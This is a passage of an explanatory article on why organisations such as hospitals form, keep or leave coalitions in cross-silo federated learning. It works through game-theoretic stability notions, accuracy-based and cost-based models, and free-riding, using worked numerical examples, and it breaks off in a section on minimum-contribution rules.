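# Why organisations form coalitions in cross-silo federated learning, and what keeps the coalitions stable

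## Cross-silo federated learning and the decision to join

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held in several places. The data holders exchange updates to the model, usually through a central server, without moving the data. In cross-silo federated learning, the holders are a few organisations, such as hospitals, banks or drug companies, and each organisation's database is a "silo". Each participating organisation is a member, and the party that combines the members' updates is the coordinator. The coordinator often handles contracts and admission as well.

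Brendan McMahan and colleagues introduced the term "federated learning" in 2016 for training across large numbers of mobile devices, and Google later used the method in its Gboard keyboard. Organisations with data they could not or would not pool then took an interest. In *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), Avent, Kairouz and colleagues named the two settings cross-device and cross-silo, and cited cross-silo proposals in reinsurance, drug discovery, medical records and manufacturing.

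A hospital invited to such a project has to decide whether to join, and with whom. It can also change its mind later. Its decision depends partly on whether other hospitals' data would improve or worsen its model, and partly on money, law and rivalry.

### One round of training

A trained model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, and training means adjusting them until the model's predictions fit the data. In federated learning the adjusting happens in rounds. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, break a round into four steps:

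1. Each member trains the current shared model on its own data. It takes a small batch of records, measures how far the predictions miss, shifts the parameters a little in the direction that shrinks the miss, and goes on to the next batch.
2. After a set number of these steps, each member uploads its altered parameters, or only the changes, to the coordinator.
3. The coordinator averages what it has received, usually giving each member a weight in proportion to the size of its dataset.
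4. The members download the average and start the next round from it.

Suppose three members hold m₁, m₂ and m₃ records, and their local training has produced parameters θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃. The coordinator computes

θ(new) = (m₁θ₁ + m₂θ₂ + m₃θ₃) / (m₁ + m₂ + m₃)

Members with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 records get weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If local training moves one parameter to 2.0, 3.0 and 4.0 respectively, its new shared value is 3.5, much closer to the largest member's value than to the smallest's. The rounds continue until the model stops improving or the members reach an agreed limit.

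Weighting members by the size of their datasets is a convention that counts every record equally. Avent and colleagues point out that when the members' data differ, it is not clear that every record should count equally. A member with little data may help to train a model that fits the larger members' data better than its own.

This kind of averaging also requires the members to hold the same fields about different people. A bank and an insurer that hold different facts about the same people need another procedure, called vertical federated learning.

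### A few organisations instead of millions of devices

Avent and colleagues say a typical cross-silo project has 2 to 100 members, and *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (2026) repeats that range. Cross-device projects can draw on up to ten billion devices. A phone takes part when it is charging and idle, and probably contributes only once to a given model. The server has no identifier for contacting it again, and 5% or more of the phones in a round are likely to drop out. An organisation, by contrast, is identifiable, is almost always available and can take part in every round.

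Each participant's decision to join matters more when there are few participants. One hospital in a group of five may hold half the data, while the loss of one phone in a million goes unnoticed. Phone users also have little to negotiate. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022) gives the example of Google, which runs the training for next-word prediction automatically inside its app. Organisations, by contrast, have long-term plans and can agree in a binding contract how to share the benefits. They are also often rivals, like two banks that want the same customers.

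For these reasons, Huang and colleagues think that game theory, which usually assumes fully rational players, suits organisations better than phone users. They do not test this judgement. A hospital's board, legal department and IT department may not want the same thing.

### Training alone or in a group

An organisation that declines to join a federation can still train a model on its own data. U(S) denotes what it gets, net of costs, from training in group S, and U(alone) what it gets from training by itself. It has a reason to join S only if U(S) is at least U(alone), and it must also consider whether another group would give it more.

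*Model-sharing Games* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2020) works through a small example in which the decision to join is already complicated. Its three players can be thought of as hospitals A, B and C, each wanting to estimate an average for its own patients, such as the effect of a procedure. A and B have 5 records each and C has 25. The records are noisy, and the true averages differ somewhat between hospitals. The table gives each hospital's expected squared error, so lower is better.

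| Who trains with whom | Error for A | Error for B | Error for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each alone | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| A with B, C alone | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.40 |
| B with C, A alone | 2.00 | 1.72 | 0.39 |
| All three together | 1.55 | 1.55 | 0.41 |

A joint estimate uses more records, which reduces the error from noise, but it also includes other hospitals' patients, which adds bias. When C trains with B, the noise part of C's error falls from 0.40 to 0.33 and bias adds 0.06, so C's total error is 0.39, just below the 0.40 it has alone. If A joins as well, the noise part falls to 0.29 but the bias rises to 0.12, for a total of 0.41, and C would do better alone. The two small hospitals gain from training with any partner, and gain most from training with each other.

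Donahue and Kleinberg call their models deliberately stylised, and accuracy is the only thing their players care about. Real organisations have more to weigh.

One reason to join is to get more data, which matters most where cases are rare. A single hospital may not see enough patients with a given disease. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025) cites work on brain tumours, where no single site held enough data to train on because the disease varies so much and laboratories prepare and stain tissue so differently. In this example, training across sites also gives a model a chance to work at other laboratories. A model trained on only one laboratory's slides may learn that laboratory's staining practices and fail on slides from elsewhere, or on the laboratory's own slides once those practices change.

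The GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, also makes it hard to pool patient records in one database, because it treats medical data as a special category with tighter rules. With federated learning, hospitals exchange model parameters and keep control of the records they collected.

A small organisation may also want to catch up with a larger rival. *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) mentions a property agency with few transactions and a farmer with little land and few sensors. Both could predict better with their peers' data. But pooling data may not close the gap. In the table above, A and B do better together than apart, yet their error is still almost four times C's.

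The first drawback of joining is a model that leans towards other members' data. Differences between the members' data distributions are called data heterogeneity, and Avent and colleagues separate several forms of it. Hospitals may see different kinds of patient, or the same kinds in different proportions. Heterogeneity is more awkward when the same inputs carry different labels, as when two hospitals draw the line between "urgent" and "not urgent" in different places. No single model can then be right for both, and some personalisation, meaning a version of the model for each member that gives more weight to its own data, may be essential.

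A less obvious drawback of joining is that the updates can leak information about the records behind them. An attacker who studies the updates or the finished model may be able to tell whether a particular person's record was in the training data, or even reconstruct parts of that data. The EDPS report describes reconstruction as complicated and likely to succeed for only a fraction of the data, but warns against assuming that updates are anonymous. Members can protect their updates by adding random noise (differential privacy), which reduces accuracy, or by encrypting them so that the coordinator can average them without reading them (homomorphic encryption), which takes more computing time. Huang and colleagues expect organisations to prefer encryption, since they have the computers and cannot accept a less accurate model.

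Even with this legal gain, somebody has to assess, case by case, whether the updates count as personal data. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), a UK government post with a regulator's advice, lists the risks to consider: an attacker might observe the patterns the models have found, follow the model over time, single out one member's update or tamper with the model. Where the risk is real, the organisations should add further privacy technology. They also need engineers to build and run the system at every site, which Kuo and colleagues' interviewees described as expensive.

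The last drawback of joining is that it can help a competitor. Collecting data costs money, and Sim and colleagues assume that no organisation will give the benefit away and risk its competitive edge without something in return. In the plain procedure, every member downloads the same model, even a rival that contributed only a tenth of the data or whose data was worthless. Benefiting from the shared model while contributing little or nothing is called free-riding. It is hard to police because the raw records never leave their owners, so nobody can compare one member's records with another's.

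### Coalitions and two kinds of game

Game theory has terms for describing such choices. A *coalition* is a set of organisations that train together, or a single organisation that trains alone. If hospitals A and B train together and C trains alone, the three form two coalitions. The *grand coalition* contains every organisation under consideration, here A, B and C.

In a *hedonic game*, each player's payoff depends only on who else is in its coalition, and no money changes hands. The table describes such a game. A's error is 1.50 when it trains with B, and this figure includes no payment from C. The idea goes back to *Hedonic Coalitions* (Greenberg and Dreze, 1980), where players care about both what they consume and which group they belong to. Later work mostly leaves out consumption. In the handbook definition from *Hedonic games* (Aziz and Savani, 2016), players care about who is in their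 own coalition but not about how everyone else is grouped.

In a *transferable-utility game*, a coalition earns a total that its members can divide in any way. If the three hospitals sell their model for €9 million, they can split the money equally, by number of records, or in any other way they agree on.

Both descriptions fit federated learning because it can produce two quite different things. One is the model, which anyone can copy at practically no cost. When A receives the shared model, there is no less of it for B and C. Sim and colleagues call such a reward "freely replicable" and draw the formal consequence: the values of the models that the members receive can add up to more than the value of the coalition's data, which could never happen with shares of a sum of money. They also doubt that money is the right currency for many coalitions, since a hospital mostly wants better predictions,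 there may be no revenue to pay anyone from, and a hospital with valuable data may be unable to afford a fee. Nothing then needs dividing, and the hedonic description is natural. (A coordinator may still hand out weaker copies to members who contributed less, which is what Sim and colleagues propose.)

The coalition's other product is income, which the members earn if they sell the model or a service based on it. A euro that goes to one member can't go to another, so they need a rule for dividing the income. The Shapley value and the least core are two such rules.

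Once the members have fixed the rule, the two kinds of game connect. Hasan (2026), in *Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning*, shows how. A coalition S produces a benefit B(S). Subtract the coordinator's operating cost C₀(S) and each member's own cost dᵢ(S), for computing, delay, lost privacy and so on, and what remains is the surplus:

W(S) = B(S) − C₀(S) − Σ dᵢ(S)

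The coordinator pays member i a transfer tᵢ(S), which leaves that member with tᵢ(S) − dᵢ(S). Every organisation can then work out its payoff in each coalition it could join and rank the coalitions by payoff. The division rule therefore affects which organisations want to join together. The rankings are enough to define a hedonic game.

Hasan also notes a limit of the hedonic description, which assumes that a coalition's payoff does not depend on what other coalitions do. If coalitions compete, a bank's payoff depends partly on whether its rivals are training together, and the theory needs a more complicated kind of game.

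### What it means for a coalition to be stable

Coalitions are stable if no member organisation has both a reason and an opportunity to leave. Definitions of stability differ over who may leave and whose permission they need.

An arrangement is *Nash stable* if no member gains by moving alone to another existing coalition or by working alone. In the table, the arrangement with A and B together and C apart is Nash stable. A's error would rise from 1.50 to 1.72 if it moved to C and to 2.00 if it worked alone, and the same is true of B. C's error would rise from 0.40 to 0.41 if it joined the pair.

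An arrangement is *individually stable* if no member can gain by moving alone to a coalition whose members would accept it. Suppose A and B treat adults and C treats children, and C would gain from joining the pair but would make the model worse for both. The arrangement is not Nash stable, because C wants to move, but it is individually stable, because A and B refuse. Hasan argues for considering this version in federated learning because a newcomer changes the model for everyone already there. It also matches how a consortium with an admissions procedure would work.

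*Core stability* holds when no set of organisations could leave, form its own coalition and all be better off. Suppose hospitals A, B and C each do better training together than alone, but A and B would do better still as a pair. The grand coalition is Nash stable because no hospital would gain by leaving alone, but it is not core stable because A and B would both gain by leaving together. The same test applies to money. If A and B could earn €7 million as a pair, and the grand coalition pays them €6 million between them, they can leave and both be richer.

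*Individual and Group Stability in Neutral Restrictions of Hedonic Games* (Suksompong, 2018) explains that every Nash-stable arrangement is also individually stable, but that neither Nash stability nor core stability implies the other. Calling a federation "stable" therefore tells readers little unless they know which definition it meets.

There may also be no stable arrangement. Aziz and Savani give a three-player example that carries over to hospitals. Each hospital likes a partnership of two best, working alone next and a group of three least. But A would rather partner with B than with C, B would rather have C than A, and C would rather have A than B. If all three train together, each would rather work alone. If all work alone, any two would rather pair up. If A and B pair up, B would rather partner with C, and C, who is alone, would accept. C would then leave B for A, and A would leave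 C for B, which brings back the first pair. The hospitals can therefore keep switching partners indefinitely, and no arrangement passes any of the three tests.

Contracts can stop members from endlessly switching coalitions. If a member needs the consent of both the coalition it would leave and the one it would join, at least one stable arrangement always exists, a result that Suksompong credits to Coralio Ballester. However, a contract may keep a hospital in a coalition it would rather leave.

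### Four kinds of evidence

Mathematical models show which conditions would make a coalition stable, given their assumptions, but not whether real organisations meet those conditions. Experiments with simulated organisations test the mathematics against real learning algorithms by dividing a dataset among the members and training models on the parts, though the experimenters still invent the members' motives. Consortia that have trained models together show what terms organisations accepted when they had something to lose. There are few such consortia, and projects that collapsed in negotiation leave few records. Interviews can uncover the reasons behind a decision. Kuo and colleagues interviewed 21 people between May and September 2025, from organisations that own data, firms that build the platforms and research groups. All of them already had experience of cross-silo federated learning,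 so organisations that never considered it are missing, and people's accounts of their employers' motives are not always accurate.

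## Models in which accuracy is the only payoff

The earlier table of errors for hospitals A, B and C comes from Donahue and Kleinberg's *model-sharing game*. It is a hedonic game in which members care only about accuracy. Training costs nothing, and each member has a fixed number of records, which rules out free-riding. These simplifications let them calculate each member's exact expected error in any coalition and check which coalitions are stable.

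### The error formula

Each hospital again estimates an average for its own patients. Hospital j has nⱼ records, and its coalition has N records in total. The noise in a single record has an average variance of μₑ, and the hospitals' true averages have a variance of σ².

A hospital that works alone has an expected squared error of μₑ/nⱼ. In a coalition that averages the members' estimates by size, its error is

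errorⱼ = μₑ/N + σ² × [Σ nᵢ² + (N − nⱼ)²] / N²

where the sum Σ runs over all members except j.

The term μₑ/N is the variance, or the error from noise, and it shrinks as the coalition gains records. The rest is bias, which is the gap between hospital j's true average and the weighted average of all the hospitals' true averages. Each other hospital i has a weight of nᵢ/N in that weighted average, so the spread in its true average adds σ²nᵢ²/N² to the squared gap. The spread in hospital j's own true average adds σ²(N − nⱼ)²/N², because the other hospitals have a combined weight of (N − nⱼ)/N.

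The formula reproduces the table, which uses μₑ = 10 and σ² = 1. When B (5 records) trains with C (25 records), B's error is 10/30 + (25² + 25²)/30² = 0.33 + 1.39 = 1.72. C uses the same estimate but has an error of only 0.39, because the estimate lies much closer to C's patients.

### Members with equal amounts of data

If M members have n records each, then N = Mn. The bracket in the formula becomes (M − 1)n² + (M − 1)²n², which equals M(M − 1)n². Dividing by N² leaves (M − 1)/M, so each member's error is

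error = μₑ/(Mn) + σ²(M − 1)/M = σ² + (μₑ/n − σ²)/M

A member working alone (M = 1) has an error of μₑ/n. As the coalition grows, the error moves steadily towards σ², because noise disappears and only the differences between members remain. Growth therefore reduces the error if n is below μₑ/σ², which is 10 records in these examples, and increases it if n is above.

| Members training together | Error with 5 records each | Error with 10 records each | Error with 25 records each |
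|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Very many | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When three hospitals have 5 records each, they all do best by training together, and this grand coalition is the only core-stable arrangement. If they have 25 records each, all three do best alone, which is then the only core-stable arrangement. With exactly 10 records each, the hospitals are indifferent to who trains with whom.

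So the more similar the partners are, the more data a hospital needs before it can do without them. If the variance of the hospitals' true averages, σ², were halved to 0.5, the threshold would double to 20 records.

### Members with unequal amounts of data

Donahue and Kleinberg show that if every member has more records than the threshold μₑ/σ², working alone is the only core-stable arrangement. If no member has more than that, the grand coalition is core-stable.

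The harder case has members on both sides. With two members, the algebra is still simple. Setting the error in the pair below the error alone gives the same condition for both of them:

1/n₁ + 1/n₂ > 2σ²/μₑ

Two hospitals of any sizes therefore either both gain from a partnership, compared with working alone, or neither does. In *Fairness in model-sharing games*, Donahue and Kleinberg (2021) pair a hospital that has 6 records with partners of different sizes. A partner with 20 records has an error of 0.491 in the pair and 0.500 alone, so it joins. With 30 records, its error is 0.333 either way. With 40 records, its error is 0.251 in the pair and 0.250 alone, so it stays out. A hospital with 5 records or fewer (half the threshold) would be an acceptable partner for a hospital of any size, because its data gets so little weight that it barely biases the result.

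Hospitals can disagree about whom to train with once there are three of them. In the example where A and B have 5 records each and C has 25, C would most like to train with one of the small hospitals, but A and B prefer each other. The Nash-stable arrangement, with A and B together and C alone, is also the only core-stable one.

Donahue and Kleinberg give an efficient procedure that always finds an individually stable arrangement for any number of members in two sizes, one below the threshold and one above it. Some of these arrangements are not core-stable, so a group of members might still leave together. Donahue and Kleinberg leave open whether a core-stable arrangement always exists when members can have any size.

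Small members always have higher errors than large members of the same coalition, but the ratio between their errors is limited. If the largest member has c times the threshold number of records, no member's error is more than 2c + 1 times another's. For the pair with 6 and 20 records, c is 2, so the limit is 5, and the actual ratio is 3.2. Voluntary membership sets a second limit. A hospital with five times as many records as another has a fifth of the error when both work alone, and training together never increases that ratio as long as every member does at least as well as it would alone.

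### Personalisation

So far every member has used the same model. Donahue and Kleinberg also analyse two kinds of personalisation.

In the simpler kind, each member mixes its own model with the shared one, choosing a weight w for its own and giving the shared one 1 − w. The best w is always below 1, so even a member with plenty of data gains at least a little from the shared model. No single member therefore wants to leave the grand coalition to work alone.

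The effect of personalisation can be large enough to make collaboration worthwhile for hospitals that would otherwise do better alone. Suppose three hospitals have 30 records each, well above the threshold of 10. Each has an error of 0.333 alone and would have an error of 0.778 if all three used one shared model. If each instead gives its own model a weight of 0.75 and the shared model 0.25, the error falls to 0.278.

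A group may still leave. Donahue and Kleinberg add a fourth hospital with 300 records:

| Arrangement | Error for each hospital with 30 records | Error for the hospital with 300 records |
|---|---|---|
| Each alone | 0.333 | 0.0333 |
| Three small together, large alone, with a chosen mix | 0.278 | 0.0333 |
| All four together, with a chosen mix | 0.280 | 0.0326 |
| All four together, with free weighting of every member | 0.269 | 0.0325 |

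When each hospital chooses how to mix its own model with the shared one, the large hospital prefers a coalition of all four, but the three small ones do slightly better without it. The large hospital's data makes up 77% of the shared model. A small hospital can give the whole shared model less weight, but it cannot reduce the large hospital's part separately.

The second kind of personalisation removes this restriction by letting each member set a separate weight for every other member's model. A hospital with 30 records would give its own model a weight of 0.81, the large hospital's 0.08 and each of the other two 0.06. The grand coalition is now best for everyone, because a member can set any other member's weight to zero and so do at least as well as it could in a smaller group. This makes the grand coalition core-stable for any combination of sizes.

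The result depends on each member choosing the right weights. A member that misjudges how similar it is to its partners could end up with a worse model than it would have trained alone.

### The price of anarchy

A stable arrangement may not have the lowest total error. The *price of anarchy* is the total error of the worst stable arrangement divided by the lowest total error of any arrangement, stable or not. A value of 1 means that letting members choose for themselves does not increase total error.

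Donahue and Kleinberg (2021), in *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning*, define total cost as the sum of the members' errors, each multiplied by that member's number of records. They prove that the price of anarchy is never more than 9 for individually stable arrangements in which each coalition has one shared model. Their example has members with 1, 8 and 15 records:

| Who trains with whom | Error for A (1 record) | Error for B (8 records) | Error for C (15 records) | Total cost |
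|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each alone | 10.00 | 1.250 | 0.667 | 30.00 |
| A with B, C alone | 2.69 | 1.136 | 0.667 | 21.78 |
| A with C, B alone | 2.38 | 1.250 | 0.633 | 21.88 |
| All three together | 1.83 | 1.253 | 0.670 | 21.92 |

Overall error is lowest when A is grouped with B. But A has a lower error with C, and C also benefits from having A, so A leaves B to join C. Grouping A with C is then the only individually stable arrangement. Its overall error is 0.45% above the minimum, far less than nine times the minimum.

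Practitioners report that coalition members tend to be similar in size, but the game does not always predict this. In this example, the smallest member pairs with the largest.

The bound of 9 comes from comparing each member's highest possible error in a stable arrangement with its lowest possible error in any arrangement. In a stable arrangement, no member has a higher error than it would have alone, μₑ/n. With μₑ = 10 and σ² = 1, a member with at least 5.5 records can never get below half of its solo error, so its worst stable error is at most twice its best. A member with fewer records can gain more from partners, but no arrangement can bring its error below σ². This limits the ratio to at most 9 for members with between 1.1 and 5.5 records, and a separate argument covers members with less data. Real ratios may be much lower than 9. If every member has at least μₑ/σ² records, the ratio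 is exactly 1.

The arrangement with the lowest total error can also be found quickly. The method starts with everyone alone and adds members to one group, smallest first, until the next member would do worse by joining. This works because a member working alone reduces the total error by joining a group exactly when it reduces its own error. Self-interest increases the total error only when members move between groups, as A did when it left B.

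Donahue and Kleinberg show that no such guarantee holds for putting everyone in one coalition or for keeping everyone apart. Either policy can produce error larger than the best arrangement's by an arbitrarily large factor. In this game, a health ministry that forced all hospitals into one federation could cause much higher error than one that let them choose.

Multiplying errors by size favours the large members. A has only one record, so its error adds little to the total. A would be best off in the grand coalition, but that has the highest total weighted error of the three arrangements that put A in a group. A ministry that gave every hospital equal weight would rank the arrangements differently, and the bound of 9 might not hold.

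### Members with similar data

In the model-sharing game, members do not know whether their own data is typical, so they can choose partners by dataset size but not by similarity. *Incentive Analysis for Agent Participation in Federated Learning* (Yi, Niu and Wei, 2025) instead assumes that all members have the same number of records, n, and that each knows how far its data lies from the group average.

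They place the members' data means on a line at equal distances Δ. There is one federation, and each member decides whether to join it. A member that stays out has a cost of a/n, where a is a constant that depends on the learning task. A member of a federation of k has a cost of

a/(kn) + the distance between its own mean and the federation's average

Yi and colleagues use "data quality" to mean a member's position on this line, not whether its data has errors or missing values. A hospital at the end of the line may have accurate, complete records of unusual patients.

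Members always form an unbroken block of neighbours. In a block of k, the two outermost members are (k − 1)Δ/2 from the average, so they stay only if a/(kn) + (k − 1)Δ/2 is at most a/n. This simplifies to k ≤ 2a/(nΔ). The block stops growing when the next neighbour would not meet this condition.

Suppose there are 25 members with n = 100 and a = 790, the values Yi and colleagues use in a plot, and that Δ = 3. The formula gives 2a/(nΔ) = 5.3, so five neighbours join. The outermost two each have a cost of 7.58, just below the 7.90 they would have alone, while the middle one's cost is only 1.58. A sixth member's cost would be 8.82, so it stays out. If every member had twice as many records, the block would shrink to two, because more of them would do better alone.

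Any five neighbours could form the block, so 21 such federations are possible, and the theory does not determine which one will form. Nobody joining is also an equilibrium, since the first member to join an empty federation gains nothing, so somebody has to bring the founding members together.

Yi and colleagues also study what happens when members reconsider their membership after every round, knowing only the federation's size and average. If the federation starts with at least one participant, its size eventually stays within one member of the equilibrium size, though it can fluctuate within that range forever. When a federation has one member too many, the members at both ends leave at the same time, then see that there is room and both come back.

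Yi and colleagues prove that the block has the lowest total cost when its size is unique and odd. But their model allows only one federation. In the example, the other 20 members work alone, although any five neighbours among them would gain from forming their own federation. Yi and colleagues also warn that the result may depend on the even spacing of the members.

### Equal accuracy and the loss of large members

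A coordinator may want all members to have similar errors, perhaps because some hospitals have little data through no fault of their own. It can weight small members' updates above their share of the data. This makes the shared model worse for the large members, who may then leave.

The model-sharing game can show how much a coordinator can achieve. In one example, two hospitals have 5 records each and a third has 10, again with μₑ = 10 and σ² = 1. The large hospital would have an error of 1.00 alone.

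| Weight of the large hospital's estimate | Its error | Error of each small hospital | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (by size) | 0.88 | 1.38 | 1.57 |
| 3/7 | 1.00 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| 1/3 (equal weights) | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.00 |

Equal weights give perfect equality, but the large hospital would leave. The coordinator can reduce the ratio from 1.57 to 1.29 before the large hospital leaves. The small hospitals would do better with perfect equality than on their own, but losing the large hospital would raise their errors to 1.50.

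Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Does Egalitarian Fairness Lead to Instability?*, derive general bounds of this kind for members at or below the threshold of μₑ/σ² records. The bound is the smallest ratio between the highest and lowest error that a core-stable grand coalition can have, and it rises as the members' sizes become more unequal. In simulations with members of 20, 40, 50 and 100 records, the ratios that the coalition achieved agreed with the bounds.

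For the hospitals with 5, 5 and 10 records, their formula gives a bound of 1.375, compared with 1.29 in the table. The bound is more cautious because the formula uses the small hospitals' error under the ordinary size-weighted average and leaves out what they gain from the new weights. A coordinator could treat the bound as a safe level, with some room for more equality below it.

Members may also care about each other. Gao and colleagues consider hospitals that work together for public benefit, and branches of the same company. In their example, four members have errors that correspond to 5, 5, 10 and 15 records when each trains alone. If all four are selfish, the largest member leaves, because its error is 0.73 in the grand coalition and 0.67 alone. The ratio between the highest and lowest error then rises from 1.78 to 2.06.

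Now suppose each member wants to minimise the average of its own error and the highest error among itself and its friends. If all four are friends, the grand coalition is core-stable, but only by a tiny margin. The largest member's average is 1.0204 if it stays and 1.0208 if it leaves.

Stability also depends on who is friends with whom. If the largest member's only friend is the member with 10 records, the largest member leaves again, which lowers its friend's error from 1.02 to 0.88. A coalition that would hold together if members cared about everyone can therefore break up if a member cares about only one partner.

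### The cost of secure aggregation

In all these models, differences between the members' data limit the size of a coalition. Jiang and Wu (2022), in *Coalition Formation Game in the Cross-Silo Federated Learning System*, study a limit that would exist even if all members had the same kind of data. They assume that the coalition uses *secure aggregation*, an encryption protocol that lets the coordinator learn the sum of the members' updates but no individual update. The coordinator's computing work grows with the square of the number of members. Jiang and Wu write the cost of a coalition with s members as

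cost = αs² + βs

where α and β are constants. Doubling the membership quadruples the first part of the cost. Accuracy, meanwhile, rises with the logarithm of the total amount of data, so each new member improves the model less than the last. At some size the extra cost must exceed the extra accuracy.

Jiang and Wu conclude that the grand coalition is rarely the best structure, and they propose a procedure in which groups merge and split to find a better one. However, their conclusion depends on counting the value of an accurate model once per coalition, which is odd because every member receives the model. Splitting eight organisations into two coalitions of four therefore counts that value twice instead of once, which would make splitting look attractive even if α were zero.

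Their own example comes out differently if each member counts the value of the model it receives. Eight organisations hold 7,500 training samples each, with α = 0.05 and β = 0.2. Together they have a cost of 4.8, or 0.6 each. In two groups of four, the cost is 0.4 each. Jiang and Wu's accuracy formula, with natural logarithms, gives a value of 3.9 for the model trained by eight and 2.2 for a model trained by four. After costs, each member is left with 3.3 in the large coalition and 1.8 in the small one, before its own training costs, which are the same in both. (The values in their worked example are higher because they leave out the logarithm, but the ranking is the same.)

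With these numbers, adding members would remain worthwhile until the coalition had about 180. Jiang and Wu put the practical limit of secure aggregation at hundreds of participants. Cross-silo projects typically have no more than 100, so the quadratic overhead is probably a minor concern for a consortium of ten hospitals. But the constants are invented, and a very large model or a slow network would increase the overhead.

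Secure aggregation may matter more because it limits personalisation. The grand coalition is always core-stable when members can weight each other's models freely, but each member then needs a different weighted sum of the updates. A coordinator that knows the weights and sees a different sum for each member can usually solve for every individual update. The organisations would need another way to keep their updates private, or each would have to settle for mixing one shared model with its own.

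### Where the assumptions matter

Members of the model-sharing game need to know how many records each of them has and roughly whether that number is above or below μₑ/σ², but they don't need to know the shape of anybody's data distribution. However, σ² describes how much the hospitals differ, which is hard to estimate before they have compared any results.

The game also uses expected errors, and an unusual hospital may do much worse than expected. With three hospitals of 5 records each, all three should join, but a hospital whose true average lies more than about 1.6 standard deviations from the mean of all hospitals would do better alone. If true averages follow a normal distribution, that is about one hospital in nine. Such a hospital may discover this only after training, when it tests the shared model on new patients. A coalition that was stable when its members joined may then lose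 some of them.

The formula is exact for estimating averages. Donahue and Kleinberg extend it to linear regression, where it holds approximately if each member has many more records than the model has inputs. There is no such formula for neural networks, whose errors depend on the design of the network and the training method. Gao and colleagues say their bounds leave out overfitting, where a model learns the quirks of its training data. The thresholds are therefore a guide to what leads members to join or leave a coalition, but a consortium could not use them to calculate how many records a partner should have. Simulations with simple classifiers suggest that grand coalitions are often stable. In *Evaluating Coalition Stability in Federated Learning Under Voluntary Client Participation*, Zal, Marchioro and Badia (2025) found that they were an equilibrium about 90% of the time if more than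 40% of the members had good data.

Allowing payments between hospitals would change some of the results. In the example with 1, 8 and 15 records, A leaves B for C, although overall error is lower when A and B are together. Suppose each hospital values a drop in its error in proportion to its number of records. Partnering with A is then worth 0.91 to B and 0.51 to C, and partnering with C is worth 0.31 more to A than partnering with B. B could pay A enough to stay, because C's highest offer and A's preference for C add up to only 0.82. The arrangement with the lowest overall error would then be stable.

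A coordinator can also use payments to steer members into groups. *Incentive Mechanism Design for Federated Learning* (Hasan, 2021) shows that a Nash-stable arrangement always exists if each member's gain is the sum of one amount per partner, and both partners in a pair receive the same amount. Whenever a member moves to increase its own gain, the total over all pairs also rises, so the moves must eventually stop. The coalition also has to earn enough to cover the payments.

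Rivalry would make organisations less willing to train together. If C trained with B in the first example, C's error would fall by 0.01 and B's by 0.28. In the model-sharing game, C accepts because it gains something and B's improvement does not harm it. If the two were competing for the same patients, C might well refuse because B would improve more.

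## Models in which contributing data is costly

In the model-sharing game, each hospital has a fixed number of records and contributes all of them. In other models, members choose how much to contribute, and every contribution has a cost. Most of these models assume that all members draw their data from the same distribution, so more data is always better for everyone. A coalition can still do badly, because each member wants the others to supply the data.

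### The shared model as a public good

A public good, such as street lighting, is something people can use without using it up, whether or not they helped pay for it. In basic federated learning, the shared model is a public good because every member downloads it, regardless of how much they contributed. A member that adds data bears the whole cost of doing so but gets only part of the benefit.

The following example uses invented numbers and the cost model from *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation* (Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy, 2023). Four identical hospitals want to estimate the same average. A hospital whose estimate rests on M samples loses 10,000/M from error, and every sample costs 1 to collect.

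A hospital that works alone and collects n samples has a total loss of 10,000/n + n, where the first term is error and the second is the burden of collection. The total is lowest at n = 100, where both terms equal 100.

If the four hospitals pool their samples freely, one more sample reduces each hospital's own error loss by about 10,000/M², where M is the number of samples in the pool. This reduction falls to 1, the cost of a sample, when M reaches 100, so no hospital gains by paying for more. The four together therefore gather only 100 samples, as many as each would have gathered alone. They save on collection, but their estimates are no more accurate.

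But the extra sample would have helped all four. Their joint benefit is 4 × 10,000/M², which falls to 1 at M = 200.

| Arrangement | Samples per hospital | Samples behind each estimate | Loss per hospital | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each alone | 100 | 100 | 200 | 800 |
| Free pooling, shared equally | 25 | 100 | 125 | 500 |
| Joint optimum | 50 | 200 | 100 | 400 |

The hospitals can't reach the optimum just by agreeing to it, because each would gain by breaking the agreement. If three of them collect 50 samples each and the fourth collects none, the fourth's loss is 10,000/150 = 67 instead of 100.

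The problem grows with the number of hospitals. Under free pooling, the pool stays at 100 samples however many join. With 16 hospitals, the best pool would have 400 samples and a total loss of 800, but free pooling gives a total loss of 1,700.

### Unequal costs

Suppose instead that the four hospitals pay 1, 2, 4 and 4 per sample. Each wants the pool to grow until 10,000/M² falls to its cost per sample, at pool sizes of 100, 71, 50 and 50 respectively. The first hospital therefore collects 100 samples, and the other three collect nothing because the pool is already larger than they would pay for.

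In *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022) prove that whenever members value accuracy equally but differ in cost, only the member with the lowest cost supplies data, and it supplies exactly as much as it would have gathered alone. They call this result "catastrophic free-riding".

The coalition is also fragile. The three free riders benefit, each losing 100 instead of the 283, 400 and 400 they would lose alone. But the contributor loses 200 either way, so even a small cost of taking part would give it a reason to leave.

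Karimireddy and colleagues apply this to a law that would make self-driving car companies share their road data. The companies would respond by collecting less, and each would have about as much data as the lowest-cost company would have gathered without the law. If a task is too expensive for every company alone, free sharing doesn't help, because no company would benefit enough to cover the cost of starting.

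### Minimum contributions and one-for-one exchange

A coordinator can stop the model from being a public good by withholding it. The simplest rule is to require a minimum contribution. In the illustration with equal costs, the coordinator would require 50 samples from each hospital. A hospital that complies loses 100, compared with 200 if it refuses and has to work alone. Each hospital therefore complies if it expects the others to, and the pool reaches the optimum. Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy prove this for any number of identical members, as long as nobody can submit invented data.

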